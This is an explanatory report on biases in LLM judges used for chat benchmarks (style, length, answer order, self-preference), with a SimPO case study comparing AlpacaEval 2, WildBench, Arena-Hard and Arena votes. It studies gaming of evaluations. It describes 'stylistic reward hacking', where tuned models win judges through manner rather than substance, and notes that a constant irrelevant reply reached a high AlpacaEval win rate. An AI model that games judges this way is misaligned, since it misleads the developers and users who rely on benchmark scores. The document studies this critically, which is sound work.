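When two models give answers of similar quality, small biases in the judge can decide which model ranks higher. Researchers study these biases by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length or tone, and checking whether the verdict changes. Judges respond strongly to features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. People do too, so it is harder to determine where judges and people differ.

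### Five criteria and an overall verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four LLM judges compare answers to Arena-Hard's prompts: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They modified the instructions so that each judge first compared the two answers on five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. Most of the tested models were versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in how developers had trained them after the base model. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the four judges:

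| Criterion | Pearson correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give the most weight to style and completeness, although the instructions don't rank the criteria. But their figures compare averages for whole models, and a model that is better at one thing is usually better at others, so even correctness tracks the overall score closely. The 0.999 correlation between style and overall scores also doesn't show that style causes the verdict. Judges may form one general impression and let it set their scores on several criteria, as people often do when they fill in rating forms.

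A factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o supports this explanation. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many ratings. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on the same hidden variable. The strengths of these links, called loadings, imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the correctness and style verdicts on the same pair of answers:

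$$0.809 \times 0.805 + 0.574 \times 0.332 - 0.103 \times 0.327 \approx 0.81$$

When GPT-4o found an answer better written, it usually found it more correct as well.

The judges also seem to have ignored the definition of style in their instructions, and probably rewarded responses that looked like good chatbot answers. The definition asks for varied vocabulary and a conversational tone, and warns against long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. The style ranking matched the overall ranking exactly, so the top-scoring model, a small Llama tuned by preference optimisation, must have come first for style too. Yet when a user asked for a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files, this model began with "What a fantastic idea!", went through six headed lists and ended with "Good luck!"

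### Errors, brevity and sarcasm

To test what changes a verdict, Feuer and colleagues altered every answer from the top-scoring model and had them judged again. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge to save money.

| Change | How they made it | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | GPT-4o mini rewrote the answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Factual error | The researchers changed one important fact | 13% |
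| Concision | GPT-4o mini made the answer as short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcasm | GPT-4o mini made the tone rude and jeering | 96% |

A score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every answer contained an error, to 15 if the answers were terse and to less than 2 if they were sarcastic. Feuer and colleagues see this as evidence that judges penalize unconventional style heavily and major errors lightly.

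But the changes differed greatly in size. In the chatbot example, the original answer advised the user to put the PDF data into the same format as the CSV data. The "wrong" version advised formatting it inconsistently and left the rest of the long answer unchanged. The sarcastic version has a jibe in almost every line, because GPT-4o mini had instructions to try to annoy the reader when rewriting. Most users would probably prefer a polite answer with one bad tip, so the 96% loss doesn't show that the judge's priorities are wrong.

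The 63% loss for concision is harder to defend, because the judge's instructions warned against rambling and told it not to favour longer answers. But the rewriting removed some content as well as padding. GPT-4o mini was told to delete "helpful tips", and its short version of the chatbot answer still names two tools for reading PDFs but no longer explains what each is for. Missing information may therefore account for part of the loss.

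The loss for repetitive wording was only 8%. It should have been much larger if the judge had applied its instructions' definition of style, because the rewrite removed varied vocabulary.

The experiment's main weakness is that no human raters compared the altered answers, and people might also have overlooked a single wrong line. The 13% therefore shows that a model can get a fact wrong in every answer and keep most of its score, but not that human voters would have marked it down more.

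Adding references to a model's answers lowered its score in tests by Feuer and colleagues. The score fell by 49% when the references were real but often irrelevant, and by 48% when they were chosen to fit GPT-4's own answers and spread through the text. GPT-4o mini's output often described the citations as unnecessary.

All these results come from Arena-Hard, and Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that other benchmarks behave the same way. They did find that the ranking of models hardly changed when they replaced Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. This could be because the judge mostly rewards an answer's general manner, or because some models are better than others on all kinds of questions.

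AlpacaEval 2 has had a more extreme failure: a constant reply unrelated to the question has reached an LC win rate of 86.5%.

### Why longer answers win

A long answer can win because it tells the reader more or because it merely looks thorough. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate these reasons by splitting the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

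$$Q_e(z|x) \propto D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)$$

Here $Q_e(z|x)$ is the quality of answer $z$ to request $x$ according to evaluator $e$. $D$ is **desirability**, the probability that the evaluator would accept the answer, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness but not on length. $H$ is **information mass**, the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy. A probability and an entropy have different units, so the formula is more useful as a claim that both parts matter than as a way to calculate quality.

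One study tested whether LLM judges reward length itself, using AlpacaEval's requests and GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than 50% of the time against the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the originals. The judge therefore doesn't reward length as such, at least when the padding is this obvious. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly, however, raised its win rate to 65.8%.

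Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer all 805 requests within five different word ranges. The baseline's answers averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The same model could gain 50 points by writing about 700 words instead of 150. Scores fell beyond that length, probably because the extra material became repetitive or inconsistent. AlpacaEval 2's length correction removes most of the effect in the first four rows but fails in the last. When nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, the regression has very few relevant cases from which to estimate the result at equal length.

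As an alternative to the regression, they propose AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length from the start. It has a baseline answer for each of the five word ranges and pairs each tested answer with the one from its own range. To check the results, 25 people who worked in the tech industry and knew language models well compared the answers too. These are the win rates for GPT-4 Turbo with three different prompts:

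| Prompt | People | Judge | LC estimate | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The first two columns show that going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 51 points with people and by 50 points with the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. These people favoured detailed answers as strongly as the judge did, and chose concise ones even less often.

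The LC win rate estimates what would happen if the answers were equally long, so it is better compared with people's verdicts at matched length than with their ordinary verdicts. At matched length the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, so the correction is rough but much more accurate for the comparison it was designed for. It is therefore a little unfair of Hu and colleagues to count the gap between the LC estimate and people's ordinary verdicts, 24 points for concise answers, as a failure of the length correction.

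Matching lengths has its own drawback, because a model that writes 700 words where 50 would do isn't penalized if its opponent also writes 700. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a long-winded answer to the standard baseline's shorter one, but people preferred the shorter one. The judge and the people agreed once a long baseline answer replaced the short one, but this replacement removed the answer that people had wanted.

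The method is more useful for checking how much of an improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO, the preference optimisation method:

| Size | Gain in win rate, standard baseline | Gain, matched length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between two thirds and five sixths of the gain remained. The training made answers about 40% longer, but according to this judge it also made them better in other ways.

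### The order of the answers

Position bias is easier to establish than length bias, because the order in which a judge sees two answers can't affect their quality. GPT-4o's choice changed with the order on 58.3% of AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of Arena-Hard pairs, and Liu and colleagues dropped those pairs.

Their prompt partly explains why the figures are so high. It allowed no ties and no explanation, so GPT-4o had to pick a winner even when the answers were almost the same. But close calls alone can't account for 58.3%. Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks a given answer with probability $p$ in either order. The probability that its two choices differ is

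$$2p(1-p)$$

If a judge has no preference for either position, swapping the order of two responses should change its verdict at most 50% of the time, which is the rate for a coin toss. GPT-4o's rate was 58.3%, so it was favouring a position on many pairs.

AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order of the two answers, so a judge's bias toward the first answer doesn't favour either model. The bias still brings their scores closer together, as any random error would. If a judge picks the first answer automatically in 40% of comparisons, a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to six, which is harder to detect with only 805 requests.

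### Judges that grade their own answers

AlpacaEval 2's default judge compares every model with its own earlier answers, because GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline. If it prefers its own writing, every other model's win rate is too low. The test in which Dubois and colleagues used three different judges gives some idea of how strong such a preference is. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline throughout, so its own win rate was always 50%. The other four models had these win rates:

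| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges produced the same ranking, and both Claude and Mistral preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to their own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models.

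Some of the movement in the table reflects how lenient each judge is overall. When Mistral replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge, its own win rate rose by 12.8 points, but those of the other three challengers also rose, by an average of 6.9. With Claude as judge, Claude's win rate rose by 2.9 points while those of the other three fell by an average of 5.6. Relative to the other challengers, Mistral gained about 6 points from judging itself and Claude about 8.5. Claude led Mistral by only 2 points when Mistral was the judge, so a slightly larger bias would have reversed their order.

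In other tests, the rankings did change. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 23 models' answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, and it ranked an earlier version of itself first, though Arena voters ranked that version third. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had models grade answers to questions that need several searches. Compared with human graders, each model was most generous to its own answers.

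### What people reward

The experiment by Hu and colleagues supports a good argument in defense of LLM judges. If people prefer longer answers as strongly as the judge does, a judge that predicts people's choices should prefer them too. Training data also support this argument. In 14 widely used preference datasets, some from people and some from models, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

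The argument works only if the benchmark is meant to predict which answers people choose. Someone comparing two answers side by side may prefer the more detailed one and miss a false statement in it. A user who acts on that statement discovers the error later. If LLM judges and human voters both overlook such errors, a benchmark can match Chatbot Arena closely without detecting them.

There is also some evidence that judges agree less with factual and reasoning tests than voters do. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, a test with fixed correct answers. The voters' Arena ratings had correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are too few to confirm the difference, but its direction is consistent with judges giving less weight to correctness than voters do.

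### How much the remedies help

**Swapping the order** of the two answers and judging again exposes unreliable verdicts but doubles the number of judgments. Liu and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct to test whether models that write better answers are also better judges. With all verdicts included, the Spearman correlation between the two abilities was 0.743 on AlpacaEval's requests and 0.793 on Arena-Hard's. After they removed the verdicts that changed with the order, the correlations rose to 0.839 and 0.971. The discarded verdicts were apparently mostly noise, but removing them also removes the closest comparisons, which matter most when two models are nearly equal. A single order may be enough to rank models of different strength, since Feuer and colleagues found that judging each pair only once hardly changed Arena-Hard's results.

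**Checklists** direct the judge to what the user asked for. In WildBench's own test, using them raised the benchmark's correlation with Arena ratings by only 0.02, too little to be sure the gain is real.

Statistical corrections can cover more than length. Dubois and colleagues point out that their regression could include other features, such as whether an answer contains lists. Arena-Hard has a similar correction for style, but in the test of 23 models by Liu and colleagues, it lowered Arena-Hard's correlation with the style-controlled Arena ranking from 0.905 to 0.882, and with the unadjusted ranking from 0.936 to 0.857.

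**Panels of different models** have produced better results, though on a small test. Verga and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as Arena-Hard's judge with three cheaper models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and averaged their scores. The ranking's correlation with the Arena's rose from 0.817 to 0.917, at less than a seventh of the cost. These values exactly match a ranking of nine models. If so, the rise in Kendall's tau from 0.667 to 0.778 means that the panel put two more of the 36 pairs in the right order. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached a correlation of 0.883 alone, so most of the gain came from not using GPT-4.

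In a jury of LLM judges, diversity matters more than the number of votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of copies of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the jury shares.

### Whether newer judges keep these biases

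Newer judges are much better at recognising a correct answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. They also measured position bias on the questions of MT-Bench, as the number of percentage points by which one position's share of wins differed from an even 50%. These are seven of the judges:

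| Judge | Released | Picked the correct answer | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 67.6% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 83.8% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 80.4% | 12.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 8.3 |

GPT-4o mini, the judge that deducted only 13% for factual errors, ranks near the bottom. Claude Opus 4.6 might well deduct more in the same experiment.

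Position bias hasn't fallen as steadily. GPT-5.4's was almost twice GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a large one even though it gave almost the same verdicts when the same pairs were repeated. Repeating a test therefore reveals this bias only if the order of the answers changes. Later models seem to have less of it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts.

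The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues report that length bias has almost disappeared, because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. These correlations are suspiciously low, since chance alone would typically produce values of about 0.02 with the 2,391 comparisons in their MT-Bench data. Judges that often agree with people should also share some of people's preference for fuller answers, so the measure may have missed the effect.

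Tests that change the length directly still find a bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding a fixed piece of harmless padding produced a bias of 0.547 in Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 in a much stronger MiniMax model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges on answers with added filler and on truncated answers. All five correctly preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. Most also preferred longer answers overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones, and both it and GPT-4o penalised filler. Switching to either of these two judges could therefore reverse a long-winded model's advantage.

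Tone can still bias some of the newest systems. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. When they rewrote the better of two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, worse than guessing. The decision models were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges, but they cost 37 times less, which makes them attractive for judging thousands of answers.

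## An 8-billion-parameter model that outscored a 70-billion one

In 2024 a tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Meta's own 70-billion version by 10 points on AlpacaEval 2, but scored below it on WildBench and Arena-Hard. Its developers had trained it with SimPO, a preference optimisation method, using another model's preferences. The case therefore tests how much a judge's score means after developers have trained a model on the preferences of a model similar to the judge.

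### How SimPO trains a model

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. They had it write five answers to each request in a public collection called UltraFeedback. A small model called PairRM, rather than a person, then scored all five by predicting which ones readers would prefer. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring became the "rejected" one.

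Training makes the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. The standard method, DPO, bases an answer's reward on how much more probable it has become than it was under a frozen copy of the original model. A chosen answer can therefore have a higher reward than the rejected one even though the model is still less likely, token for token, to write it. In one of Meng and colleagues' training runs, this was true of almost half the pairs that DPO had ranked correctly.

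SimPO drops the frozen copy and uses the average log probability per token as the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to request $x$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Without the division by length, a tuned Mistral model's answers grew from 1,868 characters to 2,345, and its LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

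SimPO also asks for a clear gap between the two rewards. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\Big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \gamma\Big)$$

For Llama 3, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.5 and the margin $\gamma$ to 1.4. If the model gives the tokens of the chosen answer a typical probability of 0.45 and those of the rejected answer 0.40, the difference in reward is 2.5 × ln(0.45/0.40) = 0.29. This is far short of 1.4, so training keeps widening the difference. It reaches the margin when the chosen answer's tokens are about 1.75 times as probable as the rejected answer's, for example 0.45 against 0.26.

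The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. If PairRM gives higher scores to responses with numbered lists and a warm opening line, the model learns to write them. Its AlpacaEval score then rises if the benchmark's judge also favors those features, whether or not users care about them.

The results depended heavily on which model labelled the preference data. Meng and colleagues later replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and adjusted $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The LC win rate of the Llama tuned with SimPO rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, while that of the DPO version rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. Both gains were larger than the original 4.4-point gap between SimPO and DPO. Yet the SimPO model's score on Arena-Hard rose by only 2.7 points, and its MT-Bench grade didn't change. Meng and colleagues conclude that high-quality preference data are important. ArmoRM may also just rank responses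 more like AlpacaEval's judge does, and these results can't distinguish the two explanations.

Another experiment by Meng and colleagues gives some evidence that imitating the labels doesn't fully explain the high score. As they raised the margin, the model agreed more often with the labelling model's preference labels, but its win rate with the AlpacaEval judge rose and then fell.

### Three benchmarks and two orders

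Lin and colleagues tested the original SimPO model, the one trained on PairRM's preferences, on WildBench and set its results beside those on the other two benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the gap between the untuned small model and the large one the tuning closed:

| Score | Llama 3 8B | 8B after SimPO | Llama 3 70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 190% |
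| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 22.6 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 169% |
| WB-Reward (no length rule) | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 64% |
| WB-Score | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 56% |

All three benchmarks show a large improvement, but its size varies between them. The tuned model is ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet on one of WildBench's two metrics, WB-Reward (14.0 to 7.2), but slightly behind on the other, WB-Score (53.9 to 55.5).

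Length explains little of the AlpacaEval result. The tuned model led by 7 points before length control, although its answers were slightly shorter on average (1,825 characters, against 1,919 for the 70B model). Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the tuned model's raw win rate is about 1.4 points.

Lin and colleagues found that SimPO improved the small model on every type of task. The improved model did about as well as the 70B model on information-seeking and creative tasks, but worse overall. The researchers concluded that AlpacaEval underestimates the 70B model, partly because of its tasks and partly because of how it prompts its judge.

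### Explaining the reversal

AlpacaEval's choice of tasks helps the small model, because few of its requests involve code or maths, where small models tend to be weakest. But this can't fully explain the result, because if the tuned model only ties with the 70B model on its best kinds of task, no mix of tasks would put it 10 points ahead. AlpacaEval's requests are also easier than WildBench's within each kind of task, but that should narrow the gap between the models, since both can answer easy requests. Something else must therefore favour the small model on requests that both can handle.

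The 8B model's higher score could reflect a real gain. Meta's 70B model had its own preference training, but SimPO may have taught the 8B model to give clearer and fuller answers to everyday questions, which don't need much knowledge or reasoning. Someone who asks how to tell whether a person is interested in a conversation might get more from a small model's well-organised answer than from a large model's careless one.

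Another possible explanation is that the model writes in a style the judge likes. An AlpacaEval example from Meng and colleagues shows how hard this is to tell apart from a real improvement. Asked what language people in Argentina speak, one small SimPO model replied in a single sentence that they speak Spanish, similar to that of neighbouring countries. The tuned Llama 3 Instruct named the dialect, added a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation, and ended with a remark on the dialect's "distinctive flavor". Meng and colleagues prefer the longer answer because it is more detailed and better formatted.

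A curious reader might too. But the item on pronunciation is partly wrong. It lists "sh" as a possible sound for "c" and "z", when Argentinians use that sound for "ll" and "y". A reader who knows no Spanish would miss the error and see only a thorough answer. Someone who just wanted the name of the language would have needed only the first sentence.

WildBench and Arena-Hard can't show how much of the gain is style, because GPT-4 Turbo also judges both, so human votes are a better check. WildBench's checklist and written analysis may focus its judge more on content, which could explain the smaller gain there. But the tasks also differ, and nobody has run AlpacaEval's requests through WildBench's judging procedure with these three models.

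### What Arena voters made of a SimPO model

The tuned Llama is not in the Chatbot Arena rankings, but a similarly tuned model is. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Google's Gemma 2 9B, this time with ArmoRM's preferences, and raised its LC win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%. They had used only automated metrics during development, so they submitted the model to the Arena to see whether people also preferred it. As of 16 September 2024, it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The untuned Gemma ranked 36th overall.

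So voters did prefer the tuned model, but only slightly. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranking for hard prompts, dated 16 October 2025, the tuned Gemma had 1267 points (±11) and the untuned one 1251 (±6). If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 16-point difference is roughly 3 to 29. The improvement is probably real, but a 16-point lead means voters would choose the tuned model over the original only about 52 times in 100.

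The ranking also includes GPT-4 Turbo in the exact version that serves as AlpacaEval 2's baseline, with 1308 points. This allows a direct comparison between the judge's preferences and the voters':

| Model | LC win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Share of votes expected against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B after SimPO | 72.4% | 44% |

Tuning raised Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 51.1% to 72.4% with AlpacaEval's judge, but Arena voters would still be expected to favour GPT-4 Turbo. On the Arena's scale, that rise is worth about 160 points, ten times the gain from voters.

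The result is nearly the same in the overall Arena ranking, which may be a fairer comparison than hard prompts for a benchmark of easy requests. A copy of the ranking on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, covers models up to March 2025. In it, the tuned Gemma had 1216 points and GPT-4 Turbo had 1250, so Gemma would be expected to get 45% of the votes between the two.

Formatting alone probably doesn't explain the tuned model's rank among voters. It ranked 69th in that copy and rose to 65th with style control, which LMSYS (2024) describes as an adjustment for answer length and the number of headings, bold passages and list elements. A model that won its votes mainly through these features should have dropped. Style control doesn't adjust for tone, though, so a friendlier tone could still have won some votes.

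In the hard-prompt ranking, the untuned 8B Llama has 1214 points and the 70B Llama has 1275. If SimPO had added 16 points to the 8B model's score, as it did to Gemma's, voters would still have preferred the 70B model about 56% of the time. This is a guess from one case, but SimPO raised the LC win rates of Gemma and the 8B Llama by similar amounts. The result suggests that WildBench, not AlpacaEval 2, ranked the two Llamas correctly.

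### What the tuning cost

After Meng and colleagues released the tuned Llama models, many people told them that the models did worse on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To investigate, the researchers repeated the training with ArmoRM's preferences at several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model.

| Learning rate (millionths) | AlpacaEval 2, LC | GSM8K | MMLU |
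|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.4 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1.0 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Up to a rate of 0.5, the model gained almost 19 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost almost nothing on the other tests. Doubling the rate added another 9 points but lowered its maths score by 20 points and its MMLU score by 7. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would choose the version that gets two in five school maths problems wrong, because the benchmark has too few maths requests to show the decline.

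Another safeguard shows the same conflict. Meng and colleagues added a term to the formula to keep the chosen answers themselves probable. In a separate set of tests, the GSM8K score recovered from 55.7 to 64.1, but the LC win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

The damage isn't inevitable, since the tuned Gemma kept its scores on both tests (88.0 on GSM8K, against 87.4 before, and 72.2 on MMLU, against 72.7) at every learning rate tried. The researchers suggest that the two model families differ in some underlying way. But AlpacaEval 2 rewarded both the damaged Llama and the undamaged Gemma, so a developer can't tell from its score whether tuning has damaged a model.

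### SOS-Bench and the two stages of training

Feuer and colleagues studied the same problem across many models. They combined 19 existing tests that have answer keys into SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style". It has 152,380 items and separate scores for world knowledge (which here includes maths, coding and reasoning), instruction following and safety.

They trained versions of Llama 3 8B in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation with DPO came second. The table shows three models before and after the second stage, named for the data in their first:

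| First-stage data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference optimisation raised every Arena-Hard score by at least half and more than doubled two of them. World knowledge fell each time, by 1 to 2 points. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for Magpie. (For UltraChat, another table in the paper gives a safety score of 46.8 after DPO, which would make the small gain a small loss.)

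After both stages, the Magpie model has by far the highest Arena-Hard score of the three but is the worst at following instructions. The Tülu model has the lowest Arena-Hard score and the best scores on everything else. Feuer and colleagues call the Magpie model's polite, wordy and instructive manner "stylistic reward hacking", meaning that it has learned what the judge rewards without improving otherwise. Anyone choosing among these models by Arena-Hard score would have picked the one that follows instructions worst, though three models are too few to establish a general rule.

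Supervised fine-tuning made more difference to the tests with answer keys. Larger datasets improved all three scores, especially instruction following, and dataset size predicted the scores better than how carefully the developers had selected the data. Arena-Hard was the only exception to this pattern.

Feuer and colleagues also report that models trained on varied data beat specialised models even on the specialists' own subjects, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of their two generalist models is Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, whose training differed in much more than the variety of its data. It also scored 13.8 on maths against 13.0 for a model trained on 860,000 maths examples, a gap well within the margin of error.

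### Whether answer keys measure what users want

Among the eight leading models that Feuer and colleagues compared, Arena-Hard scores correlated only weakly with scores on HELM (0.40) and LiveBench (0.51), while HELM and LiveBench correlated strongly with each other (0.94). They state in their abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. Eight models are too few to show this, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

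Even a true correlation of zero would count against Arena-Hard only if the other tests measured something users need, and it's doubtful that SOS-Bench does. Safety tests make up 85% of its items, and a single test of social bias, BBQ, accounts for 38%. Instruction following, probably the closest of the three to everyday usefulness, has 740 items, or half a percent. Feuer and colleagues report it separately, so the safety items don't affect its score, but its margin of error is wide because it has so few items.

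One of the safety tests, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and a model scores higher by getting more answers wrong. A model that lost some of its knowledge of chemistry would look less knowledgeable on one part of SOS-Bench and safer on another. Either change might be good or bad for a particular user, and most users would never notice.

Tests with answer keys can also miss large improvements, as MMLU may have done when the early LLaMA model learned to hold a conversation. A flat SOS-Bench score therefore doesn't prove that a gain on AlpacaEval 2 is meaningless. Maths makes up only a few percent of what people ask ChatGPT, so someone who mainly wants help writing letters might reasonably prefer the tuned Llama even though it got worse at arithmetic.

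A clear drop on a test with an answer key is more informative, because users who ask for a calculation rely on the model to get it right, and the key catches errors that judges and voters can overlook. Such tests are therefore more useful for detecting damage than for measuring how well a model serves people. The 20-point drop on GSM8K is a serious warning about the released Llama, while the world-knowledge losses of 1 or 2 points are a mild one.

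### AlpacaEval gains in later papers

Many researchers have judged their training methods mainly by chat benchmarks. Feuer and colleagues list 19 methods and datasets published from 2022 to 2024, and eight of them, including SimPO, were evaluated only with LLM judges in the main text of their papers. Later papers can then repeat the conclusions without limiting them to those benchmarks. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as one of the most popular methods and as significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly better on AlpacaEval 2, but in the four settings that Meng and colleagues tested on GSM8K, it beat DPO by less than a point in two and trailed it by 5 and 7 points in the others.

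Papers from 2026, such as Ayyagari's and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, still use AlpacaEval's requests but not its original procedure, so their scores can't be compared with older ones. Even with the standard judge and baseline, the same model's score can differ between papers. The untuned Llama 3 8B has an LC win rate of 22.9% in Lin and colleagues' table and 26.0% in Meng and colleagues', probably because the answers were generated with different sampling settings. SimPO's gain is therefore either 21.8 or 18.7 points, depending on which of these scores is used as the starting point.

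A different baseline can change a comparison much more. WildBench shows this with the judge, the tasks and the tested answers held constant:

| WildBench baseline | SimPO's gain over the untuned 8B | 70B's lead over the SimPO model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 27.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.0 | 4.5 |

SimPO's gain hardly depends on the baseline, but the 70B model's lead is almost four times as large against Haiku as against GPT-4 Turbo. A paper that used only GPT-4 Turbo could therefore report that an 8B model had nearly caught up with a 70B one, even though it was still well behind when Haiku was the baseline. A later AlpacaEval result is easiest to interpret when the same team has run the untuned model, the tuned model and a larger model under identical conditions. It also needs to be read alongside a test with an answer key, because none of those win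 rates would have shown the released Llama's loss in maths.

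## Whether Chatbot Arena votes represent users

The case for AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench rests on their agreement with Chatbot Arena, so faults in the Arena's ratings distort the evidence for both benchmarks. Random error in the ratings would make a good benchmark agree less closely with the Arena than it would with users' actual preferences. But if Arena voters and LLM judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers full of headings, the correlation rises and the benchmark looks better validated than it is.

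### Who votes and what they ask

Arena voters choose themselves, and outsiders know little about them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, criticise the lack of information about their demographics and education. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls them "a large community of model enthusiasts". According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they lean towards developers, which could mean too many puzzles, maths problems and questions about how many r's there are in "strawberry". As an illustration, it mentions that 33,000 published Arena conversations include dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. (Chaucer is probably not a large part of anyone's chatbot traffic.)

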